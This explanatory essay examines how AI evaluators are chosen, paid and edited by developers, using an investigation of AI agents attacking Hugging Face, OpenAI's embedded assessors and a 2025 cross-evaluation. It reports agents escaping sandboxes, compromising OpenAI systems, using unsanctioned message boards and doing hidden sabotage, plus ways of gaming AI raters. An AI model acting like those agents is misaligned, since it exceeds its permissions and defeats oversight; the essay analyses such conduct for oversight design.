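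Two experts' agreement on whether answers about the news were neutral was 0.72, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The company was evaluating its own product, and judging neutrality in news differs from judging the severity of AI incidents. But an overseer could measure agreement in the same way by having several people rate 50 incidents separately. If they often disagree about whether an incident was serious, an AI rating that differs from one person's is not necessarily an error, and a developer's conclusion that there was "no serious incident" partly depends on whose standard it used.

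Intent is even harder to check, because people can agree about it and all be wrong. In Zhao's example, even a complete set of records can't show what the person who approved an email understood or meant. Experiments like Anthropic's re-runs of its security incidents can help establish what a model believed, but they require new research, which may take longer than writing the original finding.

### What to disclose

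Readers can tell which of these checks a finding has passed only if its publisher tells them. Staufer and colleagues propose "audit cards" that record who conducted an evaluation, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, how they were selected and paid, and who reviewed the work. The cards also cover the evaluation's assumptions and limitations, and when its results will be out of date. They scored 20 existing reports, which averaged 0.35 out of 2 for disclosing access and resources. The scores measure openness, not quality, so a report could get full marks for the item on review by stating that it had no outside review and explaining why.

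Other proposals concern individual results. The evaluation cards by Reuel and colleagues link each score to the exact part of a benchmark and the scoring rule behind it, and show which settings are missing. When a developer and an outside party both reported a result, the developer gave none of the settings that the researchers looked for, and the outside party gave 16.6% of them. In *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026) propose that every score come with an uncertainty range and a traceable source, and that anything nobody measured be marked "not applicable" instead of scored. Under a similar rule, transcripts that a reviewer refused to read would count as unexamined rather than harmless. Raza and colleagues have not yet tested their framework in practice.

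None of these formats is designed for findings that an AI system produced, so they need some additions. For the invented finding about 100,000 transcripts, a full disclosure could look like this:

| Item | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Claim | The definition of a serious incident, the version of the policy and the period covered |
| Records | 100,000 transcripts, who stored and counted them, and how many were missing, unread or refused |
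| Models | The exact versions of the analysing and analysed models, and whether they are related |
| Prompts | The full text and settings, when the developer fixed them, and every other version it tried |
| Human share | 300 transcripts drawn at random by an outside party and read by people before they saw the AI's verdicts, with no errors found |
| Planted cases | 57 of 60 found, who wrote them, and a description of the three misses |
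| Disagreements | 400 transcripts flagged only by a second developer's model, all read by people, with no serious incident confirmed |

Some of this material has to stay private. Transcripts can contain customers' data, and planted cases stop working once developers can train models to recognise them. Goldfarb and colleagues keep their test questions secret for the same reason, but publish their standards and methods. The developer could publish the number of planted cases and the results, and leave the cases with the outside party that wrote them.

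## Who chooses, pays for and edits the analysis

An outside party can draw random samples and plant test cases only if the developer gives it access. Developers hold the records of their own models and usually decide who may examine them, so they can influence a finding without changing the analysis itself. A developer can choose the evaluator, pay it, select its records and limit its time. When AI does the analysis, the developer may also supply the analysing model and the computing time. It can ask for cuts to the draft and decide whether to invite the evaluator back. None of this requires bad faith, since a company that only wanted a competent evaluator, a quick result and no leaked secrets would do most of the same things.

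### Where a developer can influence a finding

Evaluators can test a released model without the developer's help. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists two DeepSeek models that METR evaluated in early 2025 with no company involvement. But evaluators need the developer's cooperation to examine unreleased models and internal transcripts, which only the developer has. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute did test Mythos 5.2 before its release in November, but Anthropic decides whether such a test happens.

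The choice of evaluator can bias what the public reads even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose three qualified groups would assess the same model, and one would rate its risk low, another moderate and the third high. If the developer hires the group whose earlier reports were mildest, the public reads an honest rating of "low" and never learns that the other two would have rated the risk higher.

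Evaluators can benefit from developers in ways other than fees. METR takes no money from developers for its risk assessments, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and free use of their models. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that METR itself says these benefits "incentivize" a cordial relationship with AI companies. Faculty, an outside AI business whose staff work inside Anthropic as its first "embedded evaluator", has more at stake. Its owner, the consulting firm Accenture, also has a deal to promote Anthropic's tools to large companies, so a harsh report could cost Accenture much more than an evaluation fee. The two companies' press releases did not mention this, and Anthropic did not answer NPR's request for comment.

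Developers also control the schedule. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate GPT-6 Astra before release. It reduced the scope of its work to fit that schedule, but then received four days. According to a standard that SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice.

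The prospect of future access may influence evaluators most, because it works without the developer doing anything. An evaluator that needs access to unreleased models knows that the developer can stop inviting it. Evaluators could resist this pressure more easily if developers had few alternatives to them, but Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

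Personal ties add to this in a field of a few dozen organisations. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people on one evaluation had close personal relationships with such staff. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, thinks some overlap is unavoidable because people with the necessary expertise will probably have met.

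Public evaluators depend less on developers, but they answer to government officials. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that Trump administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its reviews of AI models while the government put a new executive order into effect.

### When the developer owns the instrument

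Most of these problems are familiar from financial auditing, where companies have long chosen and paid their own auditors. But a company doesn't normally build the tools its auditors use. When an investigator relies on the developer's model to read transcripts, the developer under investigation owns the tool, which gives it several kinds of control that an ordinary audit client lacks.

The company under investigation controls how fast investigators can run the AI analysis. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI at first limited METR and Redwood to 40 million tokens a minute, then raised the limit to 180 million for the second visit and 400 million for the third. If the roughly 1,300 transcripts averaged two million tokens, running twelve sweeps over all of them would take about 13 hours at the first limit and about 80 minutes at the last. An investigator with two days on site would have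 time for the sweeps at 40 million tokens a minute, but not to repeat them many times after finding a mistake in the instructions.

The developer also decides which tasks the model will refuse, and its safeguards can block work on cyberattacks or dangerous biology. If the model runs on the developer's servers, every prompt passes through them. Unless the contract forbids it, the developer could read the prompts to learn what the investigators suspect, and prepare its answers before they question it.

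A slant in the model's judgement is harder to detect. Models tend to favour text written by models in their own family, and a developer could make this worse without intending to. If its engineers fix errors that embarrass the company sooner than errors that flatter it, the model will gradually judge the company more leniently.

If the investigator uses a competitor's model, its owner has the opposite incentive, to find fault with the examined company. The investigator would also have to send that company's transcripts to a rival's servers, and few companies would agree to that. The need for secrecy therefore tends to push investigators towards the examined developer's own model, even though they have the most reason to distrust it. One solution is to run a model on machines that neither company controls.

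### The terms of the Hugging Face investigation

The Hugging Face investigation involved nearly every kind of influence. METR published the terms in unusual detail, so they can be examined one by one.

| Channel | Terms |
|---|---|
| Scope | OpenAI set the dates, June 26 to July 13, and the two sides agreed on seven questions |
| Time | Two days on site, extended to six at OpenAI's invitation |
| Records | OpenAI assembled the transcripts, and the investigators could request more but not search its systems |
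| Payment | None, apart from about $400,000 in free API credits (use of the model through its programming interface) |
| Analysing model | GPT-5.6 Sol, with rate limits set by OpenAI |
| Editing | OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it also commented on drafts |
| Quotations | At most 30 passages of the agents' raw reasoning |

The investigation's scope probably influenced the public account more than any redaction did. It excluded the agents' use of unsanctioned message boards during training, which had been going on since May, and their continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after July 13. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, how the behaviour arose in training, and the quality of the company's response. The investigators could therefore describe in detail what the agents did, but not say whether OpenAI should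 have prevented it.

OpenAI requested one of the seven questions, whether the design of the exercise contributed to the agents' misbehaviour. The question is sensible because many of the tasks were impossible. A "yes" also suits OpenAI, because it puts part of the blame on the exercise.

The free credits came to about $67,000 for each day on site. METR considers such credits compatible with its policy of taking no payment, and nobody made money from them. However, they made the investigation dependent on OpenAI, because a non-profit paying for the same computing time would have run far fewer sweeps or used a smaller model.

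OpenAI used much of its control generously. The two extra visits and the fuller set of transcripts made the findings more detailed but hardly more favorable to the company. This is good evidence that OpenAI was not trying to suppress the main findings, but we cannot infer from it what another developer would do, or what OpenAI would do if the findings threatened a release.

The private version of the report contained more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property, and the investigators paraphrased others, marking each paraphrase with special brackets. Readers therefore can judge the agents' intentions from far fewer of their own words than the investigators could. OpenAI also redacted some context about how it had trained and used the research model behind most of the attack. According to a statement at the top of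 the report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted.

The investigators write in a footnote that they were aware their work might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after future incidents, and that this "impacted judgment calls" in drafting, editing and redacting. After feedback from OpenAI, they changed the text's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone, and they stand by their substantive claims.

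Their concern was partly for the public, since a report that frightened developers away could leave the next incident uninvestigated. But this concern would soften the text as much as a selfish one. Readers can reasonably trust the report's counts, such as the 700 attackers, more than its adjectives or the order of its findings.

OpenAI read the investigators' report before publication and could redact it. The investigators did not see OpenAI's own report on the incident, which drew partly on theirs, until it was published.

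### The dispute over what evaluators may publish

In September 2026 Amodei said that embedded evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon promised them "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on October 5, according to two people familiar with the talks. One of them said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by October 8.

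Both companies disputed part of this. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they publish. It reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by firms new to the work while the two sides get to know each other. OpenAI said it seeks only the redaction of confidential information, not approval over the full text, and that evaluators can disclose whether there were major redactions. Reuters has also seen an existing contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

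Anthropic's distinction gives the most editorial freedom to evaluators with an established reputation. Newcomers, who have the least bargaining power and the most to gain from being invited back, must get their reports approved.

The companies' main worry, according to Reuters' sources, is that evaluators embedded at one developer could carry its secrets to another, which is a serious concern when the secret is a training method worth billions of dollars. One proposed safeguard is for employees to observe the evaluators, which could make other employees less willing to speak to them. Another is to stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at a competitor at the same time. This would protect secrets but make each evaluator more dependent on a single company and less able to notice that one developer's practice is worse than another's.

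Evidence of risk is often also a trade secret. For example, both competitors and regulators are interested in how quickly a model helps to build its successor. Anthropic redacted much of this kind of evidence from METR's study of Anthropic's research. In METR's study of four developers earlier in the year, each participant similarly approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

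Security is a better reason to delay publishing a finding than to keep it secret. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the principles OpenAI published in September include time to fix problems before publication. If an evaluator finds a way to make a model help with a cyberattack, publishing the method before the developer can respond would put people at risk. A finding that a model deceives its users is much less useful to an attacker, so the same delay is harder to justify, particularly if the developer releases the model in the meantime.

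In response, more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a public letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access to AI companies and protection from retaliation. Rumman Chowdhury, a US science envoy for AI under the Biden administration, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", even if nobody says so.

### OpenAI's four assessors

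OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first embedded assessors. Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. The terms fall well short of that, and Transluce says so about its own pilot.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study of OpenAI's alignment tests, starting in early December. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs, provides the devices and must approve each team member. Transluce can use some of its own tools on the models it can access. It can also ask for more access, and it will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

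Transluce controls its own text, subject to redactions of non-public information, but it may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. An unreleased model carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. If Transluce found similar behaviour in such a model, it could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted findings, but not the public.

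Apollo Research has more people and more time. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them. The terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) allow OpenAI to ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

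That rule has a reasonable purpose, since an employee may be mistaken or guessing, but it works badly for information that only an employee would reveal. If an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI switched off a monitor for a week, and no accessible record shows this, readers will learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

Evaluators also can't speak freely with every employee. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to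 speak to others, that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and can set its own priorities within that run. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, cites a footnote in which OpenAI says the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

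The best feature of these agreements is that Apollo and Transluce may publish the conditions they work under. A reader who knows that OpenAI denied a request can give less weight to a reassuring conclusion, though having the missing evidence would be much better. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in the same week, citing 80 incidents that the state said showed a "loss of control". The wording of an assessor's report can therefore have legal consequences for OpenAI as well as affect its reputation.

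### The AEF-1 standard and its critic

Transluce will document its conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. SecureBio's disclosure about its four days used the same standard. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for independent evaluation and includes a checklist on access, time and conflicts of interest. One condition is that the developer did not exercise "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator.

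Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard has large gaps. Its question about evaluation staff covers only those who work for the developer or a direct competitor at the same time, which leaves out people who have just left or are about to join. In METR's assessment of Anthropic's research, one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, but the answer on the checklist was still correctly recorded as "No". Disclosure rules at scientific journals usually cover earlier years as well. Those at *PNAS*, for example, cover the 48 months before an author submits a paper.

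AEF-1 has another gap. It requires disclosure of a competitor's stake in an evaluator, but its condition on control mentions only the developer whose system is being evaluated. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now an assessor at OpenAI. Bak-Coleman does not claim that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and it is unclear from the public announcements whether Anthropic still holds the stake. He also argues that the standard cannot deal with the influence that the prospect of future access has on evaluators.

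These are good reasons to tighten the checklist, but the examples are less damning than they sound. He learned of the job talks from METR's own disclosures, so readers could find out about them even though the checklist did not cover them. None of the examples shows that a conflict changed a finding.

His point about competitors applies to tools as well as shareholdings. A developer whose model did the reading could influence an evaluation without owning any part of the evaluator. A checklist of this kind could easily include who made the analysing model, who ran it and who paid for it.

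### A trial that changed who picked and paid the auditors

No experiment has tested whether choosing and paying AI evaluators changes what they report. The best causal evidence comes from a study of pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan.

Gujarat requires many industrial plants to have an outside auditor measure their pollution every year. Each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor. Researchers worked with the state regulator to randomly divide 473 plants into two groups. In one group of 233, they changed several things at once. They assigned auditors to plants at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate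 reports. The remaining plants kept the old system.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter. Independent measurements showed that 59% did, so the auditors had disclosed at most about 12% of the violations. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit, which is hard to explain by careless measurement.

The new arrangement made auditors about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Plants cut pollution in response by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction coming from the heaviest polluters. Auditors who worked in both groups at the same time reported more truthfully under the new rules but kept understating pollution where the plant was their customer, so lack of skill was not the problem.

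The trial doesn't show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together. For example, random assignment might have little effect if auditors knew nobody would check their work.

The comparison with AI also has limits. Pollution from a chimney can be measured again, but an AI incident happens once, and people can honestly disagree about how to judge it. Gujarat had many interchangeable auditors, so it was easy to assign them by lottery, but few organisations can evaluate a frontier model. Several of those are non-profits that take no fee and care about the outcome, so they have less reason to please the developer than an auditor who depends on the developer for income. I expect the distortion in AI evaluation to be smaller than it was in Gujarat, but nobody has measured it.

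The trial also did not test what happens when the audited plants make the auditors' measuring equipment. If the plants had made it, random assignment and central payment would have made the auditors more honest without making the readings reliable. Repeat measurements would have helped only if the technicians used different equipment. For AI-produced analysis, the equivalent of those repeat measurements would be an outside party re-reading a random sample without using the developer's model.

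### What laws and proposals would change

Illinois's SB 315 provides for outside audits of large developers. If one counts it, NPR's report in the autumn that no law made third-party evaluations mandatory is too sweeping. Such a legal duty prevents a developer from refusing an audit, but it does not by itself stop the developer from choosing the auditor.

Developers can sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to bring in independent outside evaluators for models that pose systemic risks, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator can be found. The code also calls for adequate time, access and computing power. It treats 20 business days as adequate for most evaluations, but SecureBio had four to evaluate Astra.

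Other proposals would regulate the evaluators. California's AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state and follow rules of conduct. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state license private bodies to certify models. Developers that chose to seek certification would have gained some protection in lawsuits. Fortune (2026) describes a bipartisan federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act, that would set up licensed "independent verification organizations".

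Licensing can exclude incompetent evaluators, but Gujarat's auditors were accredited and still reported false readings for the plants that paid them. If developers can choose among licensed evaluators, the evaluators may compete by being lenient. A licensing authority could counter this by assigning evaluators to developers itself, or by repeating some of the evaluators' work and withdrawing licences from those that missed too much.

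The White House accord of September 2026 is the weakest of these remedies. It commits the signatories to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, but it is voluntary and, as Reuters points out, doesn't specify how the reviews should be conducted. OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as part of how it meets that commitment, so it has largely been able to decide for itself how the reviews are done.

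A more direct remedy is to have developers fund evaluations without choosing who does them. They could pay into a common fund in proportion to their spending on training, and a public body could assign evaluators and pay them from it. This follows the Gujarat design closely. The public body could draw evaluators at random from those qualified for each task. Some fields have only two or three qualified groups, though, so a developer would still meet the same people repeatedly.

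Redactions need a separate remedy, because a developer can still cut findings from the report of a centrally paid evaluator. An opinion column in Financial Express suggests that an independent reviewer with security expertise should decide what the public version leaves out, while the evaluator's conclusion and the reasons for each redaction stay on record. The developer could still correct errors and identify real dangers. The main difficulty is finding a reviewer whom the developer trusts with its secrets but who doesn't depend on the developer for work.

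None of these laws and proposals appears to address whose AI model an auditor may use. The EU code comes closest with its provisions on computing power, but an evaluator with plenty of computing power can still depend on the developer's model to analyze the results. An auditor could therefore satisfy every rule on payment and conflicts of interest while using the examined company's model for most of the analysis. For now, auditors and developers settle the question in contracts, such as the one that lets Transluce use "some" of its own tools at OpenAI.

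## How competing developers and overseers could rely on the same AI analysis

A contract between a developer and its evaluator does little for the developer's rivals, who may also need to rely on the findings. Suppose two developers would each slow down if the other did, but neither wants to lose customers by slowing down alone. They could agree on a limit if each could trust reports about the other. Those reports would be based on internal work records, training logs and transcripts of unreleased models, which neither company will show the other. A board or regulator that received this material could not read it all. Sharing incident reports raises a similar problem, because a developer that searches hard for incidents and reports them looks worse than one that doesn't search.

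Some of the calls for a slowdown in September 2026 included proposals for shared standards. Amodei asked for common safety standards, outside evaluators and international coordination, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other's AI models* reports that Altman backed an industry standards body and a formal process for telling the government about significant incidents. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, adds that OpenAI wants the US to lead work on global technical standards. Such standards would have to specify what developers count, how they count it and whose model they use to do so.

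### What a shared analysis could supply

Developers need common categories before they can compare incidents. The EU's AI Act calls an incident serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that lawmakers wrote this definition for AI systems and did not adapt it when they added rules for models. Of these categories, only harm to property or the environment could plausibly cover the attack on Hugging Face.

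An AI reviewer could instead sort incidents by what the agent did, such as leaving its sandbox, using credentials that nobody gave it or altering its own log. If every developer ran the same reviewer with the same instructions, the counts would also be easier to compare. Suppose two developers each have 100 escapes in a million runs. If one developer's reviewer catches 90% of them and the other's catches 30%, they will report 90 and 30 escapes, and the more careful developer will appear three times as dangerous. A shared reviewer would remove most of this difference, though it might still be more accurate on one developer's agents than on the other's.

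The settings being compared have to match too. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is "very difficult" to make sure that results are informative outside the specific settings in which evaluators test a model. An escape rate from a deliberately weakened sandbox at one company isn't comparable to one from ordinary coding work at another, whichever model reads the transcripts.

An AI reviewer could also read secret material and release only its conclusion. The model retains nothing if its operator erases its working memory after each answer, whereas a human inspector could take one developer's secrets to a competitor.

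### The cross-evaluation of 2025

The nearest precedent is from June and early July 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI ran their in-house safety tests on each other's public models. Both relaxed some safeguards for the tests, and they exchanged results before publishing to avoid major misunderstandings.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise, which used Claude to evaluate a group of models that included Claude models. The investigator was a version of Claude Opus 4 without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. It started from 250 short scenario descriptions, then played the user and invented the environment in long conversations with each tested model. Claude Opus 4 also scored the conversations, and Claude summarised some that were as long as novellas.

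The judge did not see which model it was scoring, except in rare cases where a model identified itself. Later research suggests that hiding names does little to reduce self-preference. Even so, OpenAI's o3 came out as well aligned as Anthropic's own models or better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily with misuse. Strong favouritism towards Anthropic's models would probably have prevented the result for o3. A different Claude-based investigator, which chose its own lines of attack in 50 runs per model, found no such advantage for o3, so the ranking depended partly on the method.

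The test software put OpenAI's models at a clearer disadvantage. Anthropic had built the software for Claude, and it passed tool calls as plain text instead of through OpenAI's own mechanism. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6% of transcripts. In a separate test of hidden sabotage, Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's, but Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the gap to software that discarded the models' reasoning between turns. Even a fair judge could not have corrected for this, because the weaker performance would already be in the transcripts.

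OpenAI (2025) found a similar problem in its own grader. The company tested whether models would answer 60 forbidden questions, each disguised in about 20 ways, and the grader scored Claude slightly below o3 and o4-mini. After reading a large selection of the errors, OpenAI's staff concluded that the grader's mistakes explained most of the gap. The mistakes affected every model but were more common for the two Claude models, typically when a model redirected a request instead of bluntly refusing. In one case, a landlord asked how to keep out families and disabled people without saying so. The grader passed Sonnet 4, which refused, but failed Opus 4, which listed lawful criteria and told the landlord to apply them to everybody.

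This could have happened without either company intending it. A developer mostly tries its tools on its own models, so the tools fit those models best. The same habit can also favour a rival. OpenAI's test of conflicting instructions used prompts that people had found by attacking OpenAI's models, and OpenAI says it expected Claude to do well on them. Both companies warned readers against exact comparisons.

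### What followed

According to iAfrica's *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner on Rare Joint Safety Tests*, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude shortly after their joint safety tests, alleging that OpenAI had broken its terms by using Claude data for competitive purposes. Researchers at both companies still hoped to repeat the tests.

Bowman and colleagues expected such closely coordinated tests to remain a small part of Anthropic's work, because they take a lot of organising and need expertise in unfamiliar models. They thought publishing the test materials would scale better. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic was running simulations on models from six developers, including Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

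The US government also began testing models from competing developers. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that by May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had agreements with five developers and more than 40 completed assessments. A single body that tests every company's models can at least use the same software and graders for all of them. But the agreements are voluntary, and CAISI had no permanent basis in law at the time.

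In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly negotiating a legally binding agreement to test each other's models. Rai describes the agreement as still unfinished on September 22. A binding agreement could make it harder for either company to withdraw access after an unwelcome result. As reported, it would cover only commercially available models, not unreleased ones.

The companies would also agree not to keep data from the tests. This protects secrets, but it makes disputes hard to settle. If Anthropic reported 40 failures and OpenAI contested them, nobody could check the transcripts. A neutral party could keep an encrypted copy for such cases.

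### A confidential inspector

A more ambitious proposal is to give a model that both sides trust access to records that neither will show the other. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, set out how this could work:

1. The parties agree on a model, the exact prompt, the permitted inputs and the permitted answers.
2. Each party loads its private data into a sealed computing environment.
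3. The model reads the data and answers, and separate software blocks any answer that is not on the permitted list.
4. The environment releases the answer and erases everything else.

In one of their examples, a regulator wants to know whether a business stores private user data unsafely. The business won't hand over its code, but it lets an AI model inspect the code and the database. The model can answer only yes or no. Developers could use the same arrangement to ask whether any agent in a set of transcripts had reached the internet without permission.

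Cryptography already lets two people find out which of them is richer without revealing what either owns. It works well when a precise formula can express the question, but no formula defines whether an agent had permission. Running a language model under encryption would solve this in principle, but *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) reports that it takes hundreds of seconds per token. Even at 100 seconds per token, a 1,000-token answer would take more than a day.

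Duddu and He therefore run the model in a protected area of a computer chip, which keeps out even the owner of the machine. Benchmarks they cite put the added cost of such protection below 7%. For each answer, the chip signs a statement of this form:

proof = Sign(Hash(prompt, inputs, model, answer), nonce)

Whoever checks the proof supplies the nonce, a fresh random number that prevents anyone from reusing an old proof. A rival that knows the expected hashes can confirm that the agreed model gave this answer to this prompt about these records, without seeing the records.

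The prototype also guards against leaks through the models' answers. Duddu and He trained the models to resist prompts designed to extract secrets, and had another model check each answer and rewrite it if necessary. They also padded answers to a fixed length, because the time a model takes can reveal how much it wrote. They tested open models with seven to nine billion parameters on short texts, such as encyclopedia abstracts, which is a much easier task than reading millions of tokens of agents' work.

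A sealed inspector appeals to competing developers mainly because they fix the form of its answer before anyone knows what the answer will be. A developer that dislikes the answer can't edit it, whereas an embedded evaluator writes a report and then negotiates over redactions.

### What each side must still trust

Like a hash chain, a valid proof doesn't show that the records were complete, so the parties would still need a second record that the developer can't alter. They would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, since anyone with its signing keys could forge proofs. Attackers can sometimes learn secrets by measuring a chip's timing or power use, and Duddu and He exclude such attacks from their analysis. Shumailov and colleagues suggest a neutral host but say no standard exists for who should run the system.

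A sealed model can still give wrong answers. When Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to check solutions to a puzzle about colouring the points of a network, it was right only 35% of the time. The model is old, and it did better when it could write a program to do the checking. But an inspector's mistakes would be hard to find, because outsiders see only a yes or a no. The inspector could write out its reasons and quotations for the examined developer, and leave a sealed copy for an arbitrator to open if either side appeals.

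Choosing the model is also difficult. Outsiders can usually verify which model ran only if its weights are public, which rules out the strongest commercial models. But a developer with its own copy of the model can reword its records until the model outputs "no". Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that open models make this kind of manipulation easier. As a partial remedy, each developer could submit hashes of its records before the parties choose the model by lot from an agreed list.

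A rival that can keep asking questions can learn details even from yes-or-no answers. Seven questions that each halve the range, starting with "Is it above 50%?", can narrow a percentage down to about one point. An agreement would therefore have to limit the number of questions as well as the permitted answers. Limiting what rivals learn about each other could also help address the objection, mentioned by IBTimes Australia, that the chief executives' informal agreement on pacing was a cartel. It would not satisfy critics who object to any agreement between competitors to slow down.

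### When two models disagree about a threshold

Suppose several developers sign a pact that takes effect when AI leads 30% of a developer's research. One developer uses its own model to analyze 10,000 of its work records and gets a figure of 26%. A rival's model, run on the same records in a sealed environment, gives 34%. The two figures fall on opposite sides of the threshold, so it is unclear whether the pact has taken effect.

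How much the choice of rater matters depends on how fast the figure is rising. Anthropic's published index, which Claude rates, rose by about four points a month between February and August 2026. At that pace, eight points amounts to about two months, so the choice of rater would affect when the pact starts, but probably not whether it does.

The simplest rule is to name one model, version and prompt in advance. A bias in its ratings matters little if it is the same for every developer. If the ratings are always five points too high, the parties can raise the threshold by five points, to 35%. But OpenAI's grader made more mistakes with Claude's refusals than with those of OpenAI's own models, and a fixed rater could similarly misread the way one company's staff write to each other. Developers would also learn what affects the ratings, and their researchers could write longer instructions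 to agents so that the work looked more closely supervised than it was. When the parties replaced the model, they would have to run the old and new models together for a while to measure how far the ratings shifted.

Taking the median of several raters makes it harder for one company's model to decide the outcome. With only two raters, though, the median is just their average. Here that is exactly 30%, so the result depends on whether the pact's wording is "reaches" or "exceeds". If the parties add a third model and its figure falls between 26% and 34%, that figure becomes the median, so whoever picked the model has in effect decided the result. A larger panel is safer because a single extreme figure has less influence. If five models report 26%, 28%, 29%, 33% and 34%, the median is 29%, and it would still be 29% if the developer's own model had reported 5% instead of 26%. The median doesn't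 protect against errors the models share, such as those caused by gaps in the work records.

The parties could instead calibrate the models against people's judgement. They would group the records by how the two models rated them, draw 200 at random from each group, and have people label these samples without seeing the models' ratings. The table shows a possible result.

| Rated as led by AI | Records | AI-led, according to people, out of 200 | Estimated AI-led records |
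|---|---|---|---|
| By both models | 2,400 | 190 | 2,280 |
| Only by the developer's model | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Only by the rival's model | 1,000 | 80 | 400 |
| By neither model | 6,400 | 4 | 128 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 2,908 |

The estimate is 29.1%, plus or minus about 1.5 points. If people had labelled 800 records drawn at random from the whole set, the margin would have been about 3 points. So the models' ratings are useful even though both models were wrong, because they help people choose which records to check.

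But the range still includes 30%, so calibration alone doesn't settle whether the developer has reached the limit. The pact would have to specify in advance what happens in such cases. If it took effect as soon as the top of the range reached 30%, a developer that was really below the limit would have a reason to pay for more labels, because a narrower range could fall entirely below 30%.

Calibration also depends on who labels the work. The researchers who did it know best how much direction they gave, but they work for the developer. Outsiders have only the records, with the same gaps that cause the models' errors. If the two groups disagree about what "leads" means, the 29.1% figure reflects only one group's definition. The parties would also need new labels for each developer and whenever working habits changed.

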